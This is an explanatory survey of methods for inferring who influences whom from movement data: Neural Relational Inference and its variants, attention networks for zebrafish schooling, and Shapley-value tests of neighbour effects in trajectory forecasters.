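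The convolutional network had the smallest forecasting error on ordinary episodes in both games, but its choices averaged about 57% by the same calculation, ten points below the Relational Forward Model. Although Kramár and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about architectures from two games, the result matters for attribution because it shows that a model can forecast better and yet predict the effects of an intervention less well.

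The player-moving tasks come closest to testing the idea behind the valence score, because they depend on how one agent's position affects everyone's return. They also suggest a better use of the model, in which a researcher puts agent 2 in a second, specific place and compares the two forecasts, rather than comparing agent 2's state with an average over its possible states. The comparison between two specific places has a definite meaning, and the researcher can check the result in a simulator.

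Kramár and colleagues measured the effect on the whole group, including the moved player, so their results do not isolate one player's influence on another. They also changed only positions and surroundings. They did not change any player's policy, or leave a player where it was and force it to take a different action.

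## Neural Relational Inference: recovering who interacts with whom

In the Stag Hunt study, the researchers gave their model every link in advance and then measured how much each one mattered. Often, though, an observer has only a record of how the agents moved and doesn't know which ones are linked. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduces a model for this case, usually called NRI. It infers a graph of links from the trajectories while learning how linked objects move, and its training data don't include the correct links. The hope is that a model that must use its graph to forecast movement will forecast best when the graph is right.

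### From movements to links and back

Suppose five particles move on a plane and invisible springs join some pairs. Let $x_j^t$ be the position and velocity of particle $j$ at time $t$, $x_j$ its whole trajectory, and $z_{ij}$ the type of the link from $i$ to $j$. If there are two link types, one could come to represent "spring" and the other "no spring".

NRI is a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an *encoder* turns data into a compact code and a *decoder* rebuilds the data from that code. In NRI the code is the graph. The encoder starts by linking every particle to every other and computes

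$$h^1_{(i,j)}=f^1_e\big([f_{\text{emb}}(x_i),f_{\text{emb}}(x_j)]\big),\qquad h^2_j=f^1_v\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}h^1_{(i,j)}\Big),\qquad h^2_{(i,j)}=f^2_e\big([h^2_i,h^2_j]\big),$$

where each $f$ is a small neural network. The last vector has one number for each link type, and a softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities $q(z_{ij}\mid x)$.

The second round of messages is included because two particles can appear linked when they aren't. If springs join particle 1 to particle 2 and particle 2 to particle 3, particles 1 and 3 tend to move together even with no spring between them. The vector $h^1_{(1,3)}$ depends only on the trajectories of particles 1 and 3, whereas $h^2_{(1,3)}$ also contains information about particle 2.

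The next step is to draw a definite graph from the probabilities. Training works by following small changes through the network, and a hard choice between two types would block them. Kipf and colleagues therefore drew from a smooth approximation,

$$z_{ij}=\text{softmax}\big((h^2_{(i,j)}+g)/\tau\big),$$

where $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ controls how decisive the choice is. If the noisy scores for the two types are 2 and 1, then $\tau=0.5$ gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and $\tau=0.1$ gives almost exactly 1 and 0.

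The decoder has a separate message network $\tilde f_e^k$ for each link type $k$. It forecasts the next state as the present state plus a change that depends on the messages:

$$\mu_j^{t+1}=x_j^t+\tilde f_v\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_k z_{ij,k}\,\tilde f^k_e\big([x_i^t,x_j^t]\big)\Big).$$

Researchers can also fix one type to carry no message, so that it means "no link". Kipf and colleagues used a decoder with a memory for walking people and basketball players, because a person's next move depends on more than their present position and velocity.

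Training maximises

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_j\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\lVert x_j^t-\mu_j^t\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}+\sum_{i\neq j}H\big(q(z_{ij}\mid x)\big)+\text{const}.$$

The first term penalises forecasting errors, with a weight set by the fixed variance $\sigma^2$. The second is the entropy of the link probabilities, which favours spreading probability evenly across link types. The general penalty for departing from a prior takes this form when the prior makes all link types equally likely. With two types and natural logarithms, a 50:50 guess has entropy 0.69 and a 99:1 guess has entropy 0.06. Training therefore favours the 99:1 guess only if it reduces the forecasting penalty by more than the difference, about 0.64. A prior that favours "no link" can produce a sparser graph.

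The decoder may learn to ignore the graph. Over a single time step, a particle moves almost in a straight line at constant speed, so a model without any links forecasts nearly as well as one with them. Kipf and colleagues therefore made the decoder forecast ten steps in a row from its own output, so that the errors of a model without links build up.

### Accuracy on systems with known links

The researchers tested NRI on three simulated systems, each with 50,000 training examples. In the first, springs joined half the pairs of particles on average. In the second, charged particles attracted or repelled each other with equal probability. The third was the Kuramoto model, in which oscillators pull each other's rhythms into step, again with half the pairs linked. Random guessing would get about 50% of the links right.

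| Links identified correctly | Springs | Charged particles | Kuramoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 objects: correlation between paths | 52.4% | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| 5 objects: NRI | 99.9% | 82.1% | 96.0% |
| 5 objects: encoder trained on the true links | 99.9% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| 10 objects: NRI | 98.4% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| 10 objects: encoder trained on the true links | 98.8% | 94.6% | 97.1% |

NRI's near-perfect score on springs is impressive because correlation between paths does little better than guessing there. The links it recovers are causal, since removing a spring from the simulation would change how the particles move. Its results are much weaker for ten charged particles or ten oscillators. The same encoder finds about 95% or more of those links when trained on the true graph, so the trajectories contain enough information to identify them, and the shortfall comes from the training signal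 that forecasting provides.

### Good forecasts from wrong graphs

On charged particles, Kipf and colleagues noticed that NRI forecast about as well as a version given the true graph, although it had labelled only 82.6% of the links correctly. They explained that distant particles affect each other weakly. Electric force falls with the square of distance, so a particle ten times further away exerts a hundredth of the force, and a model can mistake attraction for repulsion between distant particles with almost no effect on its forecast. The two versions were close on short forecasts, with NRI's error 1% higher after one step and 6% higher after ten. After twenty steps its error was 24% higher, so some of the wrong links do affect longer forecasts.

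On the oscillators, an ordinary recurrent network with no graph had a one-step error of 0.0003, compared with 0.0135 for the NRI decoder given the true graph. The recurrent network was still slightly more accurate after ten steps, but less accurate by the twentieth. Someone choosing between the two models by their short-term forecasts would therefore have picked the one without any links.

A graph that differs from the physical one can even give better forecasts. The researchers also trained NRI on recordings of a person walking, with 31 joints as the nodes. The physical graph is the skeleton, which connects the elbow to the wrist and so on, but a model restricted to it forecast poorly. One of the learned link types mostly connected a hand to the other extremities, especially the opposite hand. The walker's gait drives both hands, so the motion of one helps predict the motion of the other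 without causing it.

A forecast can sometimes reveal a lot about the graph. On the springs data, a decoder that linked all pairs in the same way had about 300 times NRI's error after twenty steps. How far good forecasts support a recovered graph therefore depends on how much a wrong link would have increased the forecast error, which nobody knows in advance on real data.

### What a link type means

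NRI numbers its link types, but the numbers have no built-in meaning. If we swap the encoder's two outputs and the decoder's two message networks, every forecast stays the same, but every pair that was type 1 becomes type 2. Training doesn't favour either version, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what each type stands for. The accuracy scores in the table also depend on someone having matched the learned types to "spring" and "no spring". If researchers fix one type to carry no message, only that type has a meaning from the start.

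The basketball data has no true links to compare with the link types the model learned. Kipf and colleagues used 12,000 four-second segments of the pick and roll, a play in which an attacker blocks a defender's path to free the teammate with the ball. The graph had five nodes: the ball, the ball handler, the player setting the block, and the defender assigned to each of these two attackers. The model had two link types. It mostly used one to connect the ball and the ball handler to the other three players, and the second to connect those three players to each other. The researchers concluded that the model had learned an important part of the play's structure.

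This is a reasonable description of the play, but weak evidence about who influenced whom. The types separate players by role, and a model could learn to recognise the ball handler from movement alone, since the ball travels with that player. The forecasts also don't show that the inferred types were needed, because a model with every pair linked and no types forecast at least as well. That model's message network receives the positions of both players, so it can learn when one player matters to another. The links can't have a valence either, because NRI learns from movement and receives no information about anyone's return.

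### Links that change over time

NRI assigns each pair of agents one link type for the whole trajectory. This suits objects joined by a spring, but a defender may mark one attacker and then switch to another. To let links change over time in the walking data, Kipf and colleagues ran the trained encoder again at every time step. This improved the forecasts, but they still trained the model assuming a fixed graph.

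Graber and Schwing removed that assumption in *Dynamic Neural Relational Inference for Forecasting Trajectories* (2020) by inferring a separate graph for every step. In one of their simulations, two particles move in straight lines and push a third one away whenever they come within a distance of 1 of it. The push lasts for only part of the episode, but a fixed graph has to give each pair a single label for the whole episode, which is a kind of average over time.

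This requires two sets of link probabilities. A learned prior estimates the links at step $t$ from everything up to that step. The encoder combines this with the output of a second network that processes the trajectory backwards from the end, so its estimate also uses later steps. During training, a penalty on the difference between the two estimates trains the prior to predict the encoder's links. Forecasting uses only the prior because the later steps are unknown.

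The two graphs serve different purposes in attribution. An observer explaining a recorded episode can use the encoder, and later movements may well help to show that a player was reacting to someone. But a link inferred this way relies partly on hindsight, so it doesn't show that the link was predictable at the time. Graber and Schwing found that letting links change over time improved forecasts on motion-capture and sports data. This supports the idea that relations change, but, as with fixed graphs, better forecasts are only indirect evidence that the particular links are right.

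### Several layers of links

A pair of agents can also have more than one relation at once. Someone crossing a crowded room may be walking towards a friend while trying not to bump into anyone, including the friend. A model that gives each pair a single type needs four types to cover this: neither relation, only friendship, only avoidance, and both. Each further relation doubles the number of types.

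Sun, Kauvar and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction Modeling with Multiplex Attention*, gave each relation its own layer of links instead. Their model, IMMA, also changes what the numbers on the links mean. NRI divides a total probability of 1 among the possible types of one link. In each layer $k$, IMMA divides a total weight of 1 among the other agents that might matter to agent $i$:

$$z^k_{ij}=\frac{\exp(e^k_{ij})}{\sum_{l\neq i}\exp(e^k_{il})},$$

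where $e^k_{ij}$ is the encoder's score for the pair. The weights are thus relative. If nobody matters to agent $i$, they still add up to 1.

The researchers trained the layers one at a time, starting with a single layer that they hoped would capture the most important relation. They then froze that layer and added a second, multiplying its messages by a factor that rose gradually from 0 to 1 over 500 passes through the data. In their examples of simulated crowds, the forecasts avoided collisions much better with the second layer.

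The simulated crowd had five agents. At the start of each episode, the simulator randomly assigned each agent a leader to follow, and the agents also steered to avoid collisions. The researchers scored a graph by checking whether the agent with the largest weight for each follower was the true leader. Random guessing among the four other agents would be right 25% of the time. The forecasting error below is the average distance between forecast and actual positions.

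| Model | Forecasting error | Leaders identified |
|---|---|---|
| NRI | 0.217 | 57.2% |
| NRI with several types allowed per link | 0.151 | 34.0% |
| Relational Forward Model | 0.156 | 71.5% |
| IMMA, one layer | 0.164 | 80.2% |
| IMMA, two layers trained together | 0.148 | 78.0% |
| IMMA, two layers trained in turn | 0.139 | 81.4% |

The Relational Forward Model variant used here infers its links with almost the same architecture as NRI, but is trained only on forecasting error.

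IMMA with both layers trained in turn did best at both forecasting and identifying leaders, but among the other models, better forecasts didn't always come with better identification of leaders. The version of NRI that allows several types per link forecast better than one-layer IMMA but identified less than half as many leaders. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which treats a large weight as a sign that an agent leads, though a network could just as well use large weights for agents that don't. The description of the score also doesn't specify which layer it uses when a model has two.

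The scoring also suits IMMA because every agent in this crowd has exactly one leader, and IMMA's weights always yield one. In a crowd where some agents follow nobody, the same rule would give each of them a false leader. The true graph also leaves out some influences, because an agent that swerves to avoid a stranger is responding to that stranger, but only leaders count as correct.

In a second environment, two agents worked together to move a ball to a landmark. IMMA identified 79.2% of the links, compared with 55.3% for NRI and 59.0% for the best earlier model. This dataset had only 836 episodes, about 84 of which were used for testing. When the researchers doubled the size of the crowd without retraining, IMMA's score fell to 64.3% and NRI's to 34.6%. Guessing among the nine other agents would give 11%.

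Sun and colleagues also edited the graph inside the trained model. When they gave an agent a new leader, IMMA's forecast path for that agent turned towards the new leader and the other paths stayed much the same. The Relational Forward Model produced unrealistic turns. Twenty people compared the two models' forecasts in three cases each and judged IMMA's more reasonable in 77% of the 60 comparisons. Because the edits were made to the model, they show what the model relies on. Sun and colleagues could have run a stronger test by also reassigning the leader in the simulator and comparing the agent's actual path with the forecast.

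### When some agents are out of view

In all of these tests, the model receives every agent's trajectory. Real records often omit some agents, as the basketball graph omitted six of the ten players on the court. In September 2026, Gong, Wu and colleagues measured how hidden agents affect the inferred links in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*. They simulated the same three systems with five visible agents and one to five hidden ones, then trained and tested NRI on the visible agents alone. They compared it with their own method, SIHA, which reconstructs the missing trajectories. The scores below cover only links between visible agents.

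| Hidden agents | Springs: NRI / SIHA | Charged particles: NRI / SIHA | Kuramoto: NRI / SIHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% / 99.7% | 71.4% / 79.5% | 85.0% / 91.8% |
| 3 | 72.9% / 97.2% | 62.1% / 72.3% | 65.2% / 84.0% |
| 5 | 68.8% / 93.1% | 59.0% / 66.6% | 58.3% / 68.5% |

The number of particles alone does not explain NRI's decline. When Kipf and colleagues tested NRI on ten visible particles on springs, the same total as five visible and five hidden, it identified 98.4% of the links. It did so with a quarter of the training data that Gong and colleagues used.

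A more likely reason is an unrecorded common cause. If a hidden particle is attached by springs to two visible ones, it pulls on both. NRI has no node for the hidden particle, so it may infer a false link between the visible two. The published scores count all errors together, so they don't show how many were false links and how many were missed links.

This was hard to detect from NRI's forecasts. With five hidden agents in the charged system, NRI forecast the visible particles slightly better than SIHA did (an error of 0.0033 against 0.0036) but got more of their links wrong.

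SIHA works in a loop. One network estimates the hidden trajectories from the visible ones, and an NRI model trained on complete data infers a graph from both. A second network uses that graph to improve the hidden trajectories, NRI infers the graph again, and these last two steps repeat for five rounds. The loop adds little to the scores for visible links. In the springs simulation with five hidden agents, accuracy rose only from 93.0% after the first estimate to 93.1%. Most of the gain over NRI comes from training on complete trajectories, which the ordinary NRI never received, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods had different supervision.

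Links that involve hidden agents are harder to recover. With five hidden agents in the spring system, SIHA identified 75.9% of the links between a visible and a hidden particle, and 57.0% of those between two hidden ones. In the other two systems, it scored about 52% on links between hidden agents, barely better than guessing.

Training requires complete data, which an observer who has never seen the hidden agents does not have. The researchers tried training on springs with only the visible agents' future movements as a guide, though they still gave the model the number of hidden agents. With one hidden agent, a model trained this way from scratch identified 98.2% of the visible links, well above NRI's 89.7%, although its estimate of the hidden trajectory was poor. Having a node for the missing agent seems to have helped. With two hidden agents the score fell to 72.1%, below NRI's 76.1%,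 and with four or five it was exactly 50%.

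## Attention networks applied to schools of zebrafish

Neural Relational Inference sorts links into types, and researchers must then work out what each type means. *Deep attention networks reveal the rules of collective motion in zebrafish* (Heras, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues, 2019) presents a network whose parts have a meaning from the start. One function gives the direction in which a neighbour pulls a fish, and another gives how much weight that neighbour's influence gets. Each function has few enough inputs for the researchers to plot it.

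### Forecasting which way a fish turns

The data came from nine ten-minute videos of juvenile zebrafish in a circular arena, with three videos each of groups of 60, 80 and 100 fish. Software tracked every fish. The network predicts, for one fish at a time, whether it will have turned left or right one second later. Its inputs are that fish's speed and sideways acceleration, and the positions and velocities of the fish's 25 nearest neighbours.

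Heras and colleagues first trained a network purely for accuracy. It computes 128 numbers for each neighbour, adds them up across neighbours and uses the totals to predict which way the fish will turn. On turns of between 20 and 160 degrees, it predicted the correct side 85.6% of the time, compared with 60% for a model that used only the fish's own movement. The neighbours therefore have a lot of predictive influence, but the 128 numbers are as hard to interpret as the messages in a Relational Forward Model.

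The readable version replaces them with a weighted average:

$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{25}\Pi(\alpha,\sigma_i)\,\frac{W(\alpha,\sigma_i)}{\sum_j W(\alpha,\sigma_j)},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fish's own movement, $\sigma_i$ is the position and movement of neighbour $i$ relative to it, and $p$ is the probability of a right turn. The function $\Pi$ takes six inputs and gives the neighbour's pull, which is positive for a right turn and negative for a left turn. The weight $W$ is always positive and takes four inputs: the speeds of the two fish and the two coordinates of the neighbour's position. The researchers also built in mirror symmetry, so a neighbour on the left pulls left as hard as an identical neighbour on the right pulls right.

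Suppose a fish has only two neighbours. Neighbour A has a pull of 2 and a weight of 3, and neighbour B has a pull of −1 and a weight of 1. A has three quarters of the total weight, so $z=0.75\times 2-0.25\times 1=1.25$ and the probability of a right turn is 78%.

This network correctly predicted 85.1% to 85.3% of the same turns, so making it interpretable reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The researchers took this small gap as evidence that some interactions involve more than two fish at once.

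### The rules the network found

Classic models of schooling divide the space around a fish into fixed zones of repulsion, alignment and attraction. Heras and colleagues found all three effects, but which one applied depended on speed as well as position. They call the effect *alignment* if the predicted turn changes sides when the neighbour points the other way, *attraction* if the fish turns towards the neighbour whichever way the neighbour points, and *repulsion* if it always turns away.

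For example, a fish swimming at the median speed, about three body lengths per second, tends to turn towards a slower neighbour seven body lengths to its right and slightly ahead. If a neighbour in that position is faster, the fish tends to align with it, turning right when the neighbour is heading away and left when it is heading closer. A slow neighbour only three body lengths to the side repels the fish. Fast fish align with each other, with some repulsion at close range but no attraction.

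The weight function gives more weight to close neighbours and less to those behind the fish. Faster neighbours get more weight, especially when they are close by and to the side. As the fish itself speeds up, weight shifts to the neighbours in front.

The researchers estimated how many neighbours matter using the formula $N=\exp(-\sum_i\omega_i\ln\omega_i)$, where $\omega_i$ is neighbour $i$'s share of the total weight. If all 25 neighbours have equal shares, $N$ is 25. If one has half the weight and the other 24 split the rest equally, $N$ is about 10. In groups of 100 fish, $N$ averaged 16.6, and a stricter count of the most important neighbours averaged 4.8. Both numbers could change within a fraction of a second.

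The researchers also tested the method on simulated agents with known rules. These agents turned away from very close neighbours, and otherwise aligned with those at middle distances and approached those further off. The network recovered these three zones even when the researchers changed their size or shape. In simulations that limited each agent to between 3 and 23 neighbours, the weights gave the correct average number of neighbours.

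The network applies the same functions to every fish, so they describe an average fish. Real fish differ from one another. For example, Schaerf, Herbert-Read and colleagues (2016) found in *Identifying differences in the rules of interaction between individuals* that, in pairs of mosquitofish, the fish usually in front turned towards its partner less than the other fish did.

### Does an attention weight measure influence?

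The weights are a form of *attention*, a technique common in language processing, where a network weights the words of a text before combining them. Researchers often treat the words with large weights as the reason for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks that classify text. In one negative film review, the word "waste" originally had most of the weight. Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" instead and left the output unchanged at 0.01. If very different weights give the same output, it is hard to see how either set explains it.

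Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with a trained component that has to work on every text. They trained whole networks to give similar outputs from different weights. These weights were less extreme than Jain and Wallace's, and mostly less useful. When a simpler network used them to classify film reviews, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. But on one of the four datasets, the alternative weights worked just as well.

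This reply is stronger for the fish network, because the same two small functions are applied to every neighbour in every frame. In the example above, equal weights with pulls of 3 and −0.5 would also give $z=1.25$. But if a fish has two neighbours like A, the original functions give $z=2$ and the alternative gives $z=3$. With two neighbours like B, the original functions give $z=-1$ and the alternative gives $z=-0.5$. Trajectories can therefore show which version is right if they include varied mixtures of neighbours, but not if every fish always has one neighbour of each kind.

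In a recurrent network, the vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on that word alone. The fish network also avoids this problem, because its pull function processes one neighbour at a time. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed much better with other measures of importance in simpler networks that process each word separately than in recurrent ones. On film reviews, the rank correlation with one such measure rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

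Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend testing whether a network needs its attention weights by forcing them to be equal. When Heras and colleagues did this, accuracy fell. Weights can also change from one training run to the next. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes text classifiers that were over 97% accurate but, in some training runs, gave more weight than chance to words known to be irrelevant. It is somewhat reassuring that the fish maps changed little when Heras and colleagues varied the number of layers and neurons.

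Even so, a weight is not the size of an effect. If we remove neighbour $i$ and let the remaining shares add up to 1 again, $z$ falls by

$$\frac{\omega_i\,(\Pi_i-z)}{1-\omega_i}.$$

With neighbours A and B, removing A lowers $z$ by $0.75\times 0.75/0.25=2.25$, from 1.25 to −1. With two neighbours identical to A, each has half the weight, but removing either one leaves $z$ unchanged, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. This probably happens often in a school where most fish swim in the same direction. The average of 16.6 therefore measures how widely the network spreads its weight. There may be far fewer fish whose removal would change the forecast, and a change in the forecast does not show that the real fish would turn differently.

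### Walls and shared stimuli

The network isn't given the position of the arena wall, but the neighbours' positions indicate roughly where it is. If nearly all of a fish's neighbours are on its left, the wall is probably on its right, and the fish may soon turn left whether or not the neighbours attract it. Heras and colleagues left out the moments when a fish was in the outer fifth of the arena's radius, but this removes only the most direct effects of the wall.

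They also shifted each fish's path in time by a different amount and retrained the network. The shifted neighbours had been nearby at some other moment, so they couldn't have influenced the turn, but the network still predicted it correctly 70.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that the original network mainly captures real interactions. However, the shifted neighbours improved accuracy by ten points over a forecast from the fish's own movement alone, compared with about 25 points for real neighbours. Fixed surroundings, such as the tank wall, could therefore explain a substantial part of the apparent social effect, although a network trained on real neighbours may not rely on clues about the wall as much.

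The plots support the researchers' conclusion better. With shifted paths, the clear areas of attraction, repulsion and alignment disappeared. One odd pattern remained, in which a fish seemed to turn the opposite way to a neighbour five to seven body lengths behind it. The researchers attributed this to the wall.

Shifting the paths can't rule out a common cause, such as a shadow or a vibration. It separates the fish's turn from its neighbours' movements, so accuracy would fall whether the fish was influenced by its neighbours or they all reacted to the same thing.

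One way to avoid this problem is to give the fish different reasons to react. In *A study of transfer of information in animal collectives*, Romero-Ferrero, Heras and colleagues (2023) grouped untrained zebrafish with ones trained to expect food where a light turned on. The trained fish swam to the light and the others followed. The untrained fish may have seen the light too, but they hadn't learned to associate it with food. This is good evidence that the trained fish influenced them, as long as untrained fish wouldn't approach the light by themselves.

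### Running the model for hours

A model that predicts the next move well may still produce unrealistic behaviour when it runs on its own output for a long time. Papaspyros, Escobedo and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the long-term collective behaviour of fish pairs with deep learning*, tested for this with pairs of rummy-nose tetras in a circular tank. Their network takes the last five states of both fish, including each one's distance from the wall, and predicts a probability distribution for a fish's acceleration over the next 0.12 seconds. They simulated 16.7 hours of swimming by drawing each move from that distribution.

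They then compared the simulated pairs with about four hours of real trajectories on nine measures. The first three were each fish's speed, distance from the wall and angle to the wall. The next three were the distance between the two fish, the difference in their headings and the angle at which one saw the other. The last three described how position, velocity and angle to the wall changed over time.

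The network did about as well overall as an existing mathematical model with explicit rules for attraction, alignment and avoiding the wall. On the first six measures, its largest mismatch with the real fish was 0.13 on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Both models failed to reproduce how the angle to the wall changed over time. The network's simulated fish crossed the tank too often, while the mathematical model's followed the wall too persistently.

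A third model, originally designed to forecast human paths, captured short-term movement but not how fish behave near a wall, so a test of short-term accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Its mismatches were 0.30 for distance from the wall and 0.40 for angle to it. Papaspyros and colleagues expected this, since the model lacked some of the inputs their own network had.

The zebrafish network would have to be changed before it could be tested this way, because it predicts only whether a fish will turn left or right. A simulation also requires how far and how fast the fish will go. Passing the test would not prove that a model has the right rules, since two models with very different designs did about equally well on it.

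### Position or heading?

Alignment is the hardest zebrafish rule to interpret, because a fish that appears to match its neighbour's heading may be responding only to the direction in which the neighbour lies (its *bearing*).

*Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion* (Salahshour, 2026) shows that a delay in perception can produce this illusion. Suppose a fish turns towards its neighbours, more strongly when they are close, but reacts to where they were a moment ago. A neighbour on the right that is swimming away was closer a moment ago, so the fish turns right more sharply than it would for an approaching neighbour at the same spot. An observer who uses the neighbours' present positions will see the fish turn further right when its neighbour heads right, and may conclude that it is matching headings. At other distances, the same delay can make fish appear to do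 the opposite, and if attraction fades exponentially with distance, the apparent effect reverses at a particular distance.

The one-second forecast creates a similar ambiguity. A fast neighbour three body lengths away and heading closer will soon be near enough to repel the fish, whereas one heading away will soon be far enough to attract it. A fish that responded only to position would therefore turn in opposite directions in the two cases, which counts as alignment under the definition that Heras and colleagues used. This would also explain why the area of alignment grows with the neighbour's speed. However, they found similar rules when forecasting a quarter of a second ahead, in which time a fish at median speed covers less than one body length. Their simulations showed that the method finds alignment when it exists, but did not test whether it also reports alignment when there is none,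 because all the simulated agents aligned.

The way researchers measure heading also affects the results. Heras and colleagues took a fish's orientation from its direction of travel, as most such studies do. Salahshour simulated agents that responded only to bearing, so any of the fitted social signal assigned to heading was an error. This error was at most 0.085% of the signal when the analysis used true body orientation, but up to 9% when it used direction of travel.

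Salahshour found a response to neighbours' bearing in high-speed recordings of real tetras, for which the researchers had tracked body orientation separately. The neighbours' headings helped explain how a fish turned over the next tenth of a second, but not how it turned in a window centred on the same moment. Simulations with known rules showed that neither result can establish whether fish match headings directly.

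### Following a virtual fish

Experimenters can avoid many of these problems by controlling the neighbour. *A simple cognitive model explains movement decisions during schooling in zebrafish* (Oscar, Li and colleagues, 2023) analyses experiments in which a real zebrafish swam in an arena with one, two or three virtual fish. The virtual fish swam side by side in straight lines and made U-turns near the edge. The experimenters set the number, spacing and speed of the virtual fish, so if the real fish behaved differently when these settings changed, the virtual fish caused the difference.

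When two virtual fish were close together from the real fish's point of view, the real fish followed a path between them. Once the angle between the two passed a critical value, it chose one to follow. A weighted average can't represent such a choice. If two identical neighbours are at mirror-image positions, their effects cancel in the zebrafish network, which forecasts a 50% chance of a right turn. That forecast is correct on average whether the fish keeps to the middle or picks a side at random, so a high score for forecasting turns doesn't show which the fish does.

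Robots allow similar control. The network that Papaspyros and colleagues trained has since steered a robot fish among one or four real ones. However, the robot and the real fish influence each other, so the robot's effect is harder to isolate than that of a virtual fish on a set course.

Oscar and colleagues' model has no explicit alignment rule, yet it reproduced where the real fish swam. This fits the idea that position is the main cue, but the virtual fish always faced the way they were going, so the experiments did not separate position from heading. Salahshour proposes an experiment to separate the two by turning an artificial neighbour's body while keeping its bearing fixed.

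## Pedestrian, traffic and basketball forecasters: testing whether neighbours matter

Researchers can test whether neighbours matter by experimenting on a model trained on recordings of streets or basketball games. They remove a neighbour from the model's input, or add one that was never there, and measure how much better or worse the forecast becomes. They use a model because they can't control anyone in a recording, whereas experimenters who control a virtual fish can see how a real fish responds to it.

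Models that forecast movement are common because self-driving cars and robots have to anticipate where people and vehicles will go. Most have a component for interactions between agents, and their designers often credit it with part of the model's accuracy. Makansi and colleagues tested that claim on three published models, Social-STGCNN, Trajectron++ and PECNet. All three have roughly the same design. One network encodes each agent's past movement. Another computes a message for each link from a neighbour to the *target*, the agent whose path the model forecasts. A third combines the target's own past with the pooled messages and produces several possible future paths.

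The researchers also built a variant of Trajectron++ called Trajectron++Edge. The original merges all neighbours of one type, such as all pedestrians, before linking them to the target. The variant gives each neighbour its own link, so two pedestrians can affect the forecast differently.

### Shapley values for forecasting error

Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the credit for a forecast among the target's past and its neighbours. An input scores highly if it reduces the forecasting error. For most of the models, they measured the error as the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the path the target took. PECNet doesn't output probabilities, so they used the average distance between the true path and the closest of its forecast paths.

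To leave out a neighbour, the researchers cut its link to the target, as if that agent had not been in the scene. The target's own past can't be cut this way, so they replaced it with the past of an agent that stands still.

A motionless past is a reasonable baseline but not a neutral one. A model that receives it for someone walking briskly will presumably forecast that the person stays put, which produces a large error. The target's real past will then get a large score almost regardless of what the neighbours contribute, so we can learn little about the neighbours from the fact that the target's past scores higher than they do.

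Combining scores over many scenes raises another problem, because each scene has different neighbours. The researchers took the highest-scoring neighbour in each scene and averaged these maximums over all scenes. With $\phi(x_j)$ for the Shapley value of neighbour $j$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the neighbours in a scene, this *social interaction score* is

$$\phi_{\mathcal{T}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{j\in\mathcal{T}}\phi(x_j)\Big].$$

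The social interaction score uses the maximum in each scene because usually only a few neighbours influence the target, and a plain average would dilute their effect. Suppose three neighbours in one scene reduce the error by 0.6, 0 and −0.2, and two neighbours in another scene reduce it by 0.1 and 0. The score is $(0.6+0.1)/2=0.35$, whereas the plain average over the five neighbours is 0.1.

The maximum also has drawbacks. It leaves out any neighbour that made the forecast worse, and the largest of several scores is usually above zero even if they are all noise.

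Like the links in NRI, the score does not indicate whether an agent's influence helps or hinders. A defender who blocks a player's route may make that player's path much easier to forecast, and would then get a high positive score despite hindering the player.

### Real neighbours and random ones

The researchers added a random agent to the scene to find out what Shapley value a neighbour gets when it has no influence. They took this agent from another scene, or from the same scene at a different time, and computed its Shapley value like any other neighbour's. Because the agent could not have affected the target, its value should be near zero in a good model, and real neighbours' values should be higher.

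They ran the test on three standard datasets. ETH-UCY contains 1,536 pedestrians in five scenes. The Stanford Drone Dataset has over 11,000 agents at Stanford University, including pedestrians, cyclists, skaters and cars. The driving dataset nuScenes has more than 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. On all three, the social interaction score was close to zero, and a random neighbour scored almost the same as the real ones. The real neighbours had an advantage in this comparison, because their score was the highest among several agents, while the random score came from only one.

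The researchers then used SportVU, a dataset of tracked NBA basketball games in which every scene has ten players and the ball. On this dataset, the real neighbours scored clearly higher than a random one. The errors before and after removing all neighbours show the same contrast. These errors are average distances for the closest forecast path. Only the percentages are comparable between datasets, because the datasets differ in scale.

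| Model and dataset | Error with neighbours | Error without neighbours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, ETH-UCY | 0.30 | 0.31 | 3% |
| Trajectron++, Stanford Drone | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0% |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0% |
| Trajectron++, SportVU | 4.86 | 6.62 | 36% |
| Trajectron++Edge, SportVU | 4.78 | 7.49 | 57% |
| PECNet, SportVU | 7.95 | 9.78 | 23% |

The two versions of Trajectron++ forecast basketball almost equally well, but removing the neighbours worsens the forecasts of one much more than the other, a difference of 21 percentage points. Both versions forecast the same games, so this difference comes from the models, not the players.

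Part of the increase on SportVU may come from unfamiliar input, which can make a forecast worse by itself. The researchers removed neighbours from models they had already trained, and those models had never been trained on a court with only one player. Tacchetti and colleagues avoided this problem by including graphs with missing links in their training data. Training a second model without neighbours and comparing the two would also have avoided it, and would have measured predictive influence directly.

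Shapley values can also describe a single moment of play, revealing variation that an average over a whole dataset hides. In one example from SportVU, the target's past contributed nearly all of the forecast and the other players almost nothing. In another, a counter-attack, three players and the ball contributed a lot, while the target's past contributed relatively little.

### What a score near zero means

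Makansi and colleagues warn that a model may not have learned an influence, which is a concern here because pedestrians clearly do avoid one another. When researchers know from other evidence that an influence exists, a low score for it is evidence that the model has not learned it.

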